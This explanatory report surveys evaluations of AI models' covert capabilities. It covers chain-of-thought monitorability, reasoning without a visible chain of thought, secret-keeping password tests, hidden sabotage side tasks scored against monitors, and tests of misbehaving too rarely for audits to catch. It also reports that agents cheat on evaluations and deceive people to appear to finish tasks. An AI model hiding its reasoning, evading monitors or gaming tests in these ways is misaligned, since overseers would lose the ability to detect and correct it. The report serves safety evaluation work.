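OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that models built on base models with lower perplexity reasoned better without a chain of thought. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2026) added further evidence, reporting a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and what the finished model can do without a chain of thought.

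A plausible reason for the link is that ordinary text often gives a result without the working. A base model predicting the last word of "the solution of the equation is seven" has no space to calculate, so it predicts better if it can solve the equation in a single pass, an ability that pretraining rewards millions of times.

The correlation does not show that every reduction in perplexity has this effect. A model could lower its perplexity by learning more names and dates, which would do little for its reasoning. Models with low perplexity also tend to be newer and larger, and comparing finished models cannot fully separate these influences. But draganover's proposal does not depend on knowing the cause. The proposal is for every leading company to publish the relation between its base models' perplexity and their horizons without a chain of thought, as OpenAI has done. As soon as pretraining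 ends, a developer with a reliable curve of this kind could estimate how much a new model will be able to work out without writing down its reasoning, well before the model is ready for an alignment assessment.

If lower perplexity causes the decline in monitorability, the decline will be hard to stop, because lowering perplexity is the main aim of pretraining. Developers can avoid a harmful training method more easily than they can stop improving base models.

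### The dispute over recurrent depth

Astra's design may also have contributed. In early September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer, in which the model processes the same text several times before writing a token. If the 100-layer model in the example sent the text through half of its layers a second time, its opaque serial depth would rise to 150 layers, and it could chain 30 steps between written tokens instead of 20.

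The report alarmed many safety researchers, who feared that Astra might be reasoning in "neuralese", meaning internal states that carry long trains of thought without becoming text. Greenblatt wrote that the development "may be the single worst" for AI safety to date, though he thought the amount of recurrence in Astra was probably limited. He worried more that developers would increase it until models hardly needed a chain of thought.

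Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that the depth of computation in all of OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", the company's 2023 model. Other OpenAI researchers denied that Astra uses neuralese. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had helped to write the 2025 position paper, which asked developers to evaluate and report how far their models can be monitored.

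Most critics accepted that Astra still depends on written reasoning for long tasks. The remaining dispute is over how much of its longer horizon comes from recurrence. OpenAI attributes the increase mainly to greater general ability. *Astra is hard to monitor* questions this because Astra's horizon is so far above the trend that something besides ability seems to have changed.

Pachocki's figure does not settle the question because it compares Astra with GPT-4, whereas the jump in the horizon is relative to much more recent models. If Astra's predecessor had half the depth of GPT-4 and Astra had twice the depth of GPT-4, both would fit Pachocki's description, yet Astra would be four times as deep as its predecessor. Nor does anyone outside OpenAI know how quickly the horizon rises with depth. OpenAI's November study found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of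 thought, but the most direct evidence about Astra would come from training two otherwise identical models, one with recurrence and one without, and comparing their horizons.

However much recurrence contributed to Astra's result, it is a reason to report opaque serial depth next to the horizon. If depth increased greatly, assessors would know that old results about a family of models may no longer apply, even before anyone had tested the new model.

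### Control over the chain of thought

A model that needs to write its reasoning might still word it so that the text reveals little. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced a benchmark for this ability, CoT-Control, in March 2026. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks combines a problem from an established benchmark in science, general knowledge, tool use or programming with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding certain words. The score is the share of chains of thought that comply with the instruction.

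The 13 models in the original study scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. The accompanying paper, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied only 5% of the time when told, for example, to reason about a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". Models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it, so misunderstanding was not the cause. They followed such instructions much better in their final answers.

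Larger models had somewhat more control, and models that reasoned for longer had less. Telling a model that someone was monitoring it raised its score slightly. The researchers also searched automatically for prompts that increased control, but prompts that worked on some kinds of instructions worked poorly on new kinds. This is evidence that the low scores were not simply a result of bad prompting.

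Six months later the scores were very different. In Astra's system card, OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length, between 750 and 1,250 tokens:

| Model | Share of chains of thought that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Holding length constant matters because a single slip counts as a failure. If slips were equally likely throughout a text, a model that complied 60.9% of the time over 1,000 tokens would comply about 8% of the time over 5,000 and less than 1% over 10,000. UK AISI found a similar pattern when it told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still had difficulty doing it over tens of thousands of words, 凤凰网 reports. The comparison at equal length also understates Astra's advantage, because Astra needs fewer tokens for the same problem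 and so has fewer chances to slip.

### Why reinforcement learning had opposite effects

In the March study, reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, reduced control. The score of OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, fell by more than a factor of ten as the model trained on mathematics. According to Tomek Korbak, then a researcher at OpenAI, Astra's score rose during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier OpenAI models. The November study concluded that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can both increase control.

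These findings are compatible if the effect depends on what the training rewards. A small model trained only on mathematics gets no reward for following style instructions in its reasoning. Pachocki suggested that large models differ because they now reason in the middle of conversations with people, other AI systems and tools, and developers have to supervise many of these exchanges. This makes it harder to separate the text that training shapes from the reasoning that developers want to leave alone.

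Developers can also train the chain of thought directly, by rewarding or penalising a model for what it writes there. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that this happened by mistake in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes, and notes at least one earlier incident. Such training may explain some differences between companies. Older Claude models scored higher on CoT-Control than newer ones, and one of the benchmark's creators, in the discussion of Chen, McCarthy and colleagues' *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, offered two hypotheses: the older models may have had less reinforcement learning, and their chains of thought may have come under direct training pressure.

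An assessor cannot assume that because one model scores low, its successor will too. OpenAI reasonably calls the benchmark an early warning, and in March it began publishing the scores in its system cards, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. If it had relied on the trend in the March paper, it would have expected more reinforcement learning to reduce control.

### From following instructions to hiding reasoning

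CoT-Control measures whether a model can follow harmless instructions about its reasoning, such as writing it in lowercase. OpenAI's researchers wrote that an ideal test would use models with misaligned goals of their own and see whether they could keep these goals out of the chain of thought. CoT-Control tests that ability only indirectly. A model might be good at avoiding a word but bad at avoiding a subject, and keeping a secret is more like avoiding a subject.

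Models may also be better at making their reasoning harder to monitor than at making it easier. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra's reasoning was less revealing when the prompt asked it to be hard to monitor than when the prompt asked it to be easy to monitor, but the request to be easier to monitor brought no improvement over Astra's normal behaviour. Results also depend on the wording of the prompt. With the benchmark's default prompt, Mythos Preview had more control over its reasoning than the later Mythos 5.1, whereas with a prompt from UK AISI, control increased more with scale. A test suite should keep the prompt wording fixed and report results for several types of instruction separately.

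Korbak found that control over the chain of thought and ability without one were strongly correlated across a few generations of OpenAI's models, possibly because a model that hardly needs its chain of thought can follow an arbitrary rule about it without making its answer worse. A suite should still measure both for now, because a few generations are too few to establish that the two always rise together, and OpenAI's own study found that different parts of training affect them. They also support different inferences. A short horizon without a chain of thought suggests that complex reasoning will appear somewhere in the text, while low control suggests that the model won't be able to choose what the text reveals.

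A model can do hidden work on tasks that are beyond its horizon. *Astra is hard to monitor* makes this objection to OpenAI's suggestion that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need no chain of thought. In a long task, the model can openly write out a great deal of reasoning that looks innocent by itself. Only the reasoning that would reveal its purpose has to stay within what it can do silently.

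### Ability to stay silent and actual silence

Both measures concern what a model can do when asked. A model that could solve a 40-minute problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out, because doing so usually improves the answer and training has rewarded it. In OpenAI's tests that gave no incentive to hide reasoning, Astra's chain of thought was on average less informative than its predecessor's, mainly because it was shorter, but it remained almost perfectly informative on some tasks. UK AISI limited its finding about omitted content to models given explicit instructions, and gave no figures for how often models omit content in real use.

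Measuring that habit requires a different kind of test, such as the intervention-based evaluations in *Monitoring Monitorability*. The researchers change something in the model's situation, for example by adding a hint, and observe whether its behaviour changes. They then check whether someone reading the chain of thought could have known that the change had influenced the model. If the hint alters many answers but the chain of thought seldom reveals this, the model is leaving out something that matters, intentionally or not. An assessor can use this result to judge how complete the chain of thought usually is, and the horizon and CoT-Control scores to judge how much less complete it could become if the model had a reason to hide something.

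## Tests of keeping secrets and choosing when to act

Secret keeping needs its own tests because a model that can reason silently may still mention what it is doing. In Anthropic's example, a model is told never to reveal a secret code. A model that can solve a 40-minute maths problem without a chain of thought might still reveal the code while thinking about the instruction, whereas one that can barely solve a one-minute problem silently might keep it perfectly.

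Poor secret keeping is also a less dependable protection than poor opaque reasoning. Further training could give a model the control it needs to keep secrets, whereas the limit on opaque reasoning comes partly from the model's design.

Anthropic tests its models on keeping secrets, on acting rarely or selectively, and on hidden tasks that require both abilities. The results are much of the evidence for its August 2026 claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

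### The password test

The purest test of secret keeping resembles the secret-code example. Anthropic gives the model a password and tells it never to reveal it, even in its reasoning. Another model, the investigator, tries to extract the password over a long conversation. The password has no use in any task, so the tested model only has to avoid writing it. The result is a survival curve, which gives the share of conversations in which the password is still secret after a given number of turns.

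In April 2026, no recent model reliably kept its password secret. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, followed by Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, which did about equally well. Anthropic published the curves only as a chart. *Covert Capabilities*, hugobowne's notes on the April system card, reports that Opus 4.6 had still kept its secret in about 20% of conversations after 120 turns, while Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview were close to zero after 60 to 80 turns. Each model had 50 conversations, so the 95% confidence interval for the 20% figure is roughly 11% to 33%.

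The 20% survival rate depends heavily on the length of the conversation. If the risk of a slip were the same at every turn, a chance of only 1.3% per turn would be enough to bring Opus 4.6 down to 20% after 120 turns. At that rate, it would still have kept the password secret in about 76% of conversations after 20 turns. The test is therefore much less reassuring about short audits than about long ones.

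Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, published in June, repeated the test with 150 conversations per model and with Mythos Preview as the investigator instead of Opus 4.6. Mythos 5, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 held out longest, though again none was very robust. Some turns included reasoning, and in some the investigator had written the opening words of the tested model's reply. Mythos Preview did worse over whole conversations because these kinds of turn came up at different rates for different models. When Anthropic compared similar turns, Mythos Preview was about as good as Mythos 5 and among the best models. A benchmark would have to keep the mix of turns the same for every model, or its scores would partly reflect the investigator's behavior.

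The ability to keep a secret also seems to differ from the control over chain of thought that CoT-Control measures. When UK AISI ran that benchmark with its own prompt, Mythos Preview followed instructions about its chain of thought 78% of the time, compared with 64% for Mythos 5, but it did not keep its password longer than Mythos 5 did. CoT-Control requires a model to follow an instruction about wording while answering an exam question, whereas keeping the password requires it to resist someone who keeps asking.

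### Hidden-task tests

A secret is harder to keep while acting on it. SHADE-Arena, which pairs an ordinary task with a harmful side task, tests this with another AI model as the monitor. A run counts as a success only if the model completes the side task and the monitor's suspicion score stays below a threshold. The rate of undetected success is therefore a product:

P(undetected success) = P(completes the side task) × P(not flagged, given that it completes it).

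A model that completes 90% of its side tasks and escapes notice in 5% of those cases scores 4.5% for completing tasks undetected. A model that completes 5% and escapes notice in 90% of those cases gets the same score. The first model can carry out sabotage but usually gets caught, so it would become dangerous if the monitor got worse, while the second usually escapes notice but can't do much. An assessor needs both rates, and preferably also the share of runs in which the model tried.

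In April, Anthropic reported that the rate for runs with long chains of thought had risen from about 0% in earlier models to about 3.8% in Mythos Preview. The system card gives 4–5% for Mythos Preview across its settings with visible reasoning, against 0–3% for Opus 4.6, whose rate fell to zero when it reasoned at greatest length. Anthropic called the increase modest but notable. It may come from only a few tasks. Anthropic averages the rate over 24 tasks, so a model that always succeeded at one and never at the others would score 4.2%. In June, Anthropic noted that the successes of Mythos 5 and earlier models were concentrated on a small set of tasks.

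Anthropic also runs some tests in which the monitor sees the model's actions and messages but not its chain of thought. The difference between the two conditions shows how much of the monitor's success depends on reading the chain of thought.

| System card | Model | Undetected success, monitor reads the reasoning | Undetected success, monitor does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 0–3% | – |
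| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | 4–5% | – |
| June 2026 | Mythos Preview | – | 15.5% |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 | near 0% (9.2% with a tuned prompt) | 14.4% |
| September 2026 | Mythos Preview | about 16–17% | slightly above 25% |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 | 16–17% | about 25% |

(A dash marks a figure that appears only in a chart.)

Mythos 5 is a good example of a capable saboteur that gives itself away. It attempted the side task in nearly every run, and the monitor caught essentially every attempt when it could read the model's reasoning. When the monitor could not read the reasoning, Mythos 5 did almost as well as Mythos Preview. Its near-zero score therefore reflects poor secret keeping and applies only when its reasoning is being read. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's argument presumes that developers detect misalignment mainly by reading reasoning, and asks what happens where nobody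 reads it. The last column is the relevant one for those settings.

The rise between June and September is weak evidence about the models' abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 used a newer monitor and, for each model, the best of several prompts found by an automated search. Mythos Preview's score rose from 4–5% in April to about 16–17% in September, though the model had not changed. In April, Anthropic thought the lower score was close to the highest that prompting could produce. Either that was wrong or the new monitor is more lenient, and Anthropic did not publish a comparison that would show which. Scores can be compared within a system card but not across different ones. In the Mythos 5.1 card, the new model did no better than Mythos Preview at SHADE-Arena.

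Mythos Preview did better on a second hidden-task test, Minimal-LinuxBench. Anthropic built it from tasks that Redwood Research had shared privately, and considers it closer to how its own staff use the models. In April, Anthropic sampled 200 of 1,948 pairs of main and side tasks. With extended reasoning off, Mythos Preview completed 69 side tasks but rarely avoided detection. hugobowne gives an undetected rate of 1.2%, based on a chart of a related run. The margins of error were too wide to rank Mythos Preview against Opus 4.6. In June, Mythos 5 scored zero against a monitor that reasoned before giving its verdict.

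By September Anthropic was calling the test LinuxArena. It used the same new monitor as for SHADE-Arena and searched separately for the prompts that worked best on LinuxArena. Mythos 5.1 completed the side task undetected in about 22% of attempts with reasoning off and 13% with it on, the highest rates of any Claude model so far. With reasoning off, it completed about half of the side tasks, so the monitor must have missed roughly 44% of those it completed. Most attempts still failed or were flagged, which fits the claim that no Claude model can do this reliably. But an undetected success rate of about one in five offers little reassurance where a single act could do the damage.

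These results also bear on the distinction between opaque reasoning and secret keeping. Mythos 5.1 scored almost the same on SHADE-Arena with reasoning off as at maximum effort, so it can evidently do many of these side tasks without writing out its reasoning. Finding out how complex a task such a model could do silently would require harder side tasks.

### How far the score depends on the monitor

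UK AISI tested Mythos 5 before its release in June, using a different set of hidden tasks, ControlArena. It found the model better than Mythos Preview at completing harmful side tasks without detection, whereas Anthropic had found it worse. Against a weak monitor given only the model's actions, Mythos 5 completed more than 60% of the side tasks, and the monitor's AUC was below 0.60, where guessing would give 0.50. A stronger monitor did much better but still missed some cases.

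Anthropic attributed the disagreement to differences in tasks and monitors. That is plausible, and it is a problem for ranking models by such a test. Each score depends on both the model and the monitor, and changing the monitor can apparently reverse the order of two models as well as shift both scores. A suite could run every model against a weak, a medium and a strong monitor and keep all three fixed for as long as possible. A developer that replaces a monitor should rerun a few older models, as Anthropic did in September.

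### Judging an opportunity

Standard hidden-task tests require the model to attempt the side task every time, but a misaligned model outside a test could wait for a good opportunity.

Anthropic has no dedicated test of this ability, and one would be hard to build. Whether an opportunity is good depends on the defences in place, so the evaluator needs many situations with known and varied chances of detection. The right choice is usually to do nothing, so a shrewd model gives the evaluator very few attempts to score. A model that never acts also leaves the same record whether it is waiting sensibly or cannot tell which situations are promising.

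Anthropic reran the hidden-task tests with prompts that told Mythos Preview to be selective. On SHADE-Arena, the most effective prompt raised the rate of undetected success to about 35% of attempts, but the model attempted only one of the tasks.

That 35% is almost no evidence about the model's judgement. Many runs of the same task can show how often the model succeeds at it, but they provide only one observation of its ability to choose between tasks. If that observation counts as one good choice out of one, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share of good choices runs from 2.5% to 100%.

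Luck could easily have produced the same result. Suppose Mythos Preview can succeed 35% of the time at three of the 24 tasks and never at the other 21. Its average would be 4.4%, in line with its measured score. If it picked one task at random, it would have a 12.5% chance (3/24) of choosing one of those three. Anthropic also refined its prompts on SHADE-Arena itself and reported the one that did best. If Anthropic had tried five prompts and the model had picked at random each time, the chance of it choosing one of the three tasks at least once would be 49%.

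Minimal-LinuxBench is the fairer test because nobody had tuned the prompts on it. The same prompt made Mythos Preview attempt fewer side tasks there, but its rate of undetected success per attempt fell because it had picked the wrong ones. Anthropic concluded that either the SHADE-Arena result was a coincidence or the model finds its chances easier to judge in SHADE-Arena. Together, the two results are weak evidence that Mythos Preview lacks this ability, and they don't give a usable number for comparing it with another model.

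An evaluator could learn more from the same tasks by asking the model, before each one, to estimate its chance of succeeding undetected, and then requiring it to attempt the task. An AUC would measure how well the estimates separate successes from failures. It would still reflect only the estimates the model reports, which could be deliberately inaccurate.

### Acting very rarely

A model that cannot recognize a good opportunity could instead misbehave so rarely that an audit would probably miss it. If it misbehaved in one conversation in 100,000, an audit of 500 conversations would find no cases 99.5% of the time, while ten million conversations in real use would contain about 100. Keeping to such a rate is difficult because each conversation starts afresh. The model cannot count earlier conversations, so it has to make something like a random draw in each one.

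Anthropic tests this with a design from Serrano and colleagues (2026). Anthropic tells the model to do something harmless 1% of the time, such as using a particular variable name in a program, and then runs the same request 4,000 times. A perfectly calibrated model would act about 40 times.

| What the model has to work with | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
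| A random identifier in the prompt | 19 | 8 | 2 |
| A ready-made procedure for a random choice | 14 | 22 | 18 |
| A hint to think of a strategy first | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Programming tasks that vary from run to run | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The models acted only when they had an obvious source of randomness or when someone else had supplied a strategy. Every model scored zero on the varied tasks, which come closest to real use. Mythos Preview often reasoned that 1% is very low, so the answer must be no, which gives the same answer every time. Even with the random identifier, all three models tended to second-guess themselves when the result of their own method was to act. Mythos Preview seldom returned to its original plan, so its low count in that row reflects hesitation more than inability to find a method.

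Results for later models have been similar. Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 in September acted at rates below 1% in the two easier settings and never in the others. Claude Opus 5 came closest to the target in both easier settings, but it too scored zero wherever it had to find its own source of randomness.

A model that scores zero out of 4,000 could still be acting at a rate of up to about 0.075%, or one in 1,300, at 95% confidence. A model that acted once in 10,000 runs would have a 67% chance of scoring zero. Anthropic notes that acting less often than intended, as models did in the easier settings, makes a model harder to catch in an audit of fixed size. The transcripts are stronger evidence than the zero score, because they show that the models had no working method.

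The target of 1% is also far too high for hiding, because an audit of 500 conversations would have less than a 1% chance of missing behaviour that frequent. Because models failed at an easier version of this strategy, Anthropic concludes that they can't carry it out under realistic conditions. That inference is reasonable for a model that deliberately sets itself a rate, but it doesn't cover context-dependent misalignment, where a model misbehaves only on some unusual kind of input and so has a low rate without choosing one.

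### The secret is in the prompt

In the password and hidden-task tests, the words the model must avoid are in its prompt throughout. As Anthropic acknowledges, this may make passing the tests harder than hiding an aim acquired in training, so low scores may understate a misaligned model's ability to keep secrets.

A second feature of the password test has the same effect. The investigator knows there is a password and asks for it, whereas an auditor looking for misalignment doesn't know what the model might be hiding, or whether it is hiding anything.

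Other features make the tests easier than the real case. In the hidden-task tests, the prompt includes the task and the fact that a monitor is watching, so the model doesn't have to form the aim or work out for itself that it needs to be careful. In the low-rate test, the model is allowed to discuss its decision openly, while a model with something to hide would have to decide silently. Overall, these two tests could either overestimate or underestimate a model's ability. The password test fairly clearly underestimates it, so a failure there is weak evidence that a model would also reveal an aim of its own.

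As a remedy, Anthropic has suggested training the secret into a copy of the model, for example as a hidden goal, and then seeing whether the copy reveals it during ordinary work. The prompt would contain neither the secret nor any instruction that looked like part of a test. Comparing the copy's score with the original's score on the prompted version would show how much difference the prompt makes. This would be expensive for a benchmark suite, because evaluators would have to train a new copy of every model they wanted to compare. Outside evaluators also usually lack the access to do so.

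## Tests of long and complex work

A model that can hide a plan still has to carry it out. Copying itself outside the company, or corrupting the training of a later model, would take many actions, and one serious mistake could end the attempt. Assessors have therefore treated poor reliability on long tasks as evidence that a misaligned model could do little damage.

### How errors add up over a long plan

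If a plan succeeds only when the model gets every step right, and it gets each step right with probability q, independently of the other steps, then a plan of n steps succeeds with probability qⁿ.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

If a model's success rate on each step rose from 99% to 99.9%, its score on a test of single steps would hardly change, but it would usually succeed at a 100-step plan instead of usually failing.

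The calculation treats every error as final, but agents can notice and fix mistakes. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but fixes nine out of ten errors has an effective error rate of 0.1%, so its chance of completing 100 steps is 90% instead of 37%. Models have become better at recovering from errors. METR's researchers read a sample of failed runs and found that GPT-4 kept repeating a failed action in 12 of 31, compared with 2 of 32 for o1, a later OpenAI model. Fixing mistakes helps less with a covert plan, because the agent cannot undo a mistake that has already alerted a monitor.

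Failures also cluster on particular tasks. GPT-5 succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person around two hours, but it always succeeds at roughly a third of them, always fails at another third, and gets mixed results on the rest. A misaligned model could do harm with just one plan of a kind it can reliably complete, so its average success rate may make it look safer than it is.

### How METR measures the time horizon

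METR tests reliability on long work by giving agents tasks of very different lengths, a method that the tests without a chain of thought borrowed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

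METR timed the tasks by paying professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, to attempt them. The attempts took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, so a task that takes one person one hour and another person four hours counts as a two-hour task. For 21 tasks, METR estimated the time instead.

Each agent then attempted each task about eight times. Every run counts as a success or a failure, and where a task has a graded score, the agent has to reach a human level to succeed. METR then fits the logistic curve described earlier, in which h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls. The same curve gives the horizon t at any other reliability P:

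t = h × [(1 − P)/P]^(1/k).

Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% reliability were four to six times shorter than at 50%. A ratio of five corresponds to a k of about 0.86. For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the curve then gives these values:

| Reliability | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| 95% | 24 minutes |
| 99% | 3.5 minutes |

The last two rows extend the curve well beyond what METR considers measurable. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and that a few broken ones could distort the result. Still, the table shows why the choice of reliability matters. If a plan fails when any of its several long parts fails, the relevant horizon is the one at 80% reliability or higher. If a model can retry unnoticed, the 50%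 horizon may be enough.

The fitted curve is also flatter than it would be if errors were independent. If an agent had the same chance of failing in every minute of work, its success rate would halve each time the task grew by one horizon, and it would complete a task ten times longer than its horizon only 0.1% of the time. The fitted curve gives 12%, partly because tasks of equal length differ in difficulty and some very long ones are easy for models. An assessor who multiplied the success rates of individual steps would therefore be too confident that models can't complete long plans.

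A horizon of 12 hours refers to how long the work would take people who are new to the project. Agents are usually several times faster. On a small set of METR's own programming jobs, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and the agents' results matched the contractors' times. A task that takes a newcomer 12 hours could therefore take a company's own engineer between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours, and the engineer's time is the better comparison for sabotage inside that company.

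METR calculates the uncertainty by bootstrapping. It redraws the families of tasks, the tasks within them and the runs at random, fits the curve again, and repeats this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results forms the confidence interval. Because a hard set of tasks lowers every model's horizon, the growth trend is more certain than any one model's horizon.

This procedure treats the human times as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, added the uncertainty in those times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in the times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which METR's averages leave out, raised the horizons by 28–47%. This correction is large because people failed nearly half of their attempts on the longer tasks. The doubling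 time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility that remains untested.

### From two seconds to a working week

In 2025 Kwa and colleagues estimated the time horizon of leading models, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. They found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, when GPT-2's was two seconds. The horizon for completing tasks 80% of the time grew at nearly the same rate.

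METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, enlarged the set to 228 tasks and shortened the estimated doubling time of models' horizons since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Much of the change came from the choice of tasks. The estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a statistical mistake had lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones.

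METR also had too few long tasks to measure the strongest models precisely. Only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and it had timed people on just five of those. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, there are few failures to use in estimating the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or about 16 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

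In November, METR released a new version with much longer tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

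| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 seconds | – | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | METR, January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.7 hours | 1.0–2.8 hours | METR, January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours | METR, January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | Cotra |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a working week | – | Faisal |

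In January, Cotra expected the leading time horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of 2026 and gave a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours, roughly a working week.

Equal multiples on this scale may not be equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Two models with horizons of 5 and 25 minutes might therefore differ only trivially in ability.

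### Capability and cheating in the Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, drew on more than the time horizon. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists the capability evidence as six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenge tasks, information from the companies about their use of agents, and public accounts of what AI had done. In one benchmark, MirrorCode, an agent must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents completed versions of this task that would take people weeks.

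METR found that agents could do weeks of engineering work when progress was easy to check, as in rebuilding software, finding vulnerabilities or making a program faster. They did much worse on tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an adversary. A covert plan would need all three, which helps explain why METR concluded that, despite their engineering ability, agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation.

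METR found that in some apparently successful runs on the longest tasks, the agent had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated. Agents also routinely overstepped their limits or deceived people to finish hard tasks or appear to finish them. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

Cheating of this kind can inflate a horizon considerably. Suppose a model appears to succeed at half of its 16-hour tasks, but one success in five involved cheating. Counting those successes as failures lowers its success rate to 40%, and on a curve with the usual slope its horizon falls from 16 hours to about 10. METR now searches for suspicious runs automatically and by hand, and several people review them before it finalizes the scores.

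Counting a cheat as a failure gives a better estimate of how well the agent does the intended work, but it can also hide ability. Finding a flaw in an evaluation takes skill, and the agent might have solved the task honestly if the flaw had not been there. Benchmark results should show the honest success rate side by side with the cheating rate, which measures a propensity that bears directly on misalignment.

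### How the argument from unreliability aged

METR's 50% horizon of 101 minutes for Claude Opus 4 implies an 80% horizon of about 20 minutes. This supports Anthropic's 2025 premise that the model was unreliable beyond tens of minutes of autonomous work. Anthropic wrote that its relatively simple safeguards and alignment assessments were effective because of this weakness and the model's poor deception skills. A working week is about 24 times as long as Opus 4's 50% horizon, so current models no longer have this protective weakness on well-specified software tasks.

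Anthropic used similar tests to judge whether its models could automate research and development. This matters for misalignment because a model that does most of a company's research has more chances to undermine it, and people check less of each piece of work. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's report did not adequately support this conclusion.

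By August Anthropic itself had less confidence in its tests. Axios reported that Anthropic had written of its internal Model 2 that its most concrete task-based evaluations "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". A task can help to rule out a dangerous ability only while models fail at it. Once they pass, evaluators know that the models have reached a certain level, but not how far beyond it they are. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

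### Surveys, interviews and research speed-up

Because fewer tests are now informative, assessors have turned to evidence from inside the companies. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, relying mainly on a questionnaire that Anthropic filled in, an interview with a researcher, and one demanding task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun. (NanoGPT speedruns are contests to train a small language model as quickly as possible.) METR judged the model substantially more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. It thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was not certain.

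A developer can also estimate how much faster its research goes because of AI, for instance by surveying its staff. Anthropic reported in August that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code it merged into its products, but that research was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The two statements are compatible. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged,

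overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − f) + f/s].

If coding takes half of researchers' time and AI makes it ten times faster, their work overall goes only about 1.8 times faster. If coding took no time at all, their work would still go only twice as fast.

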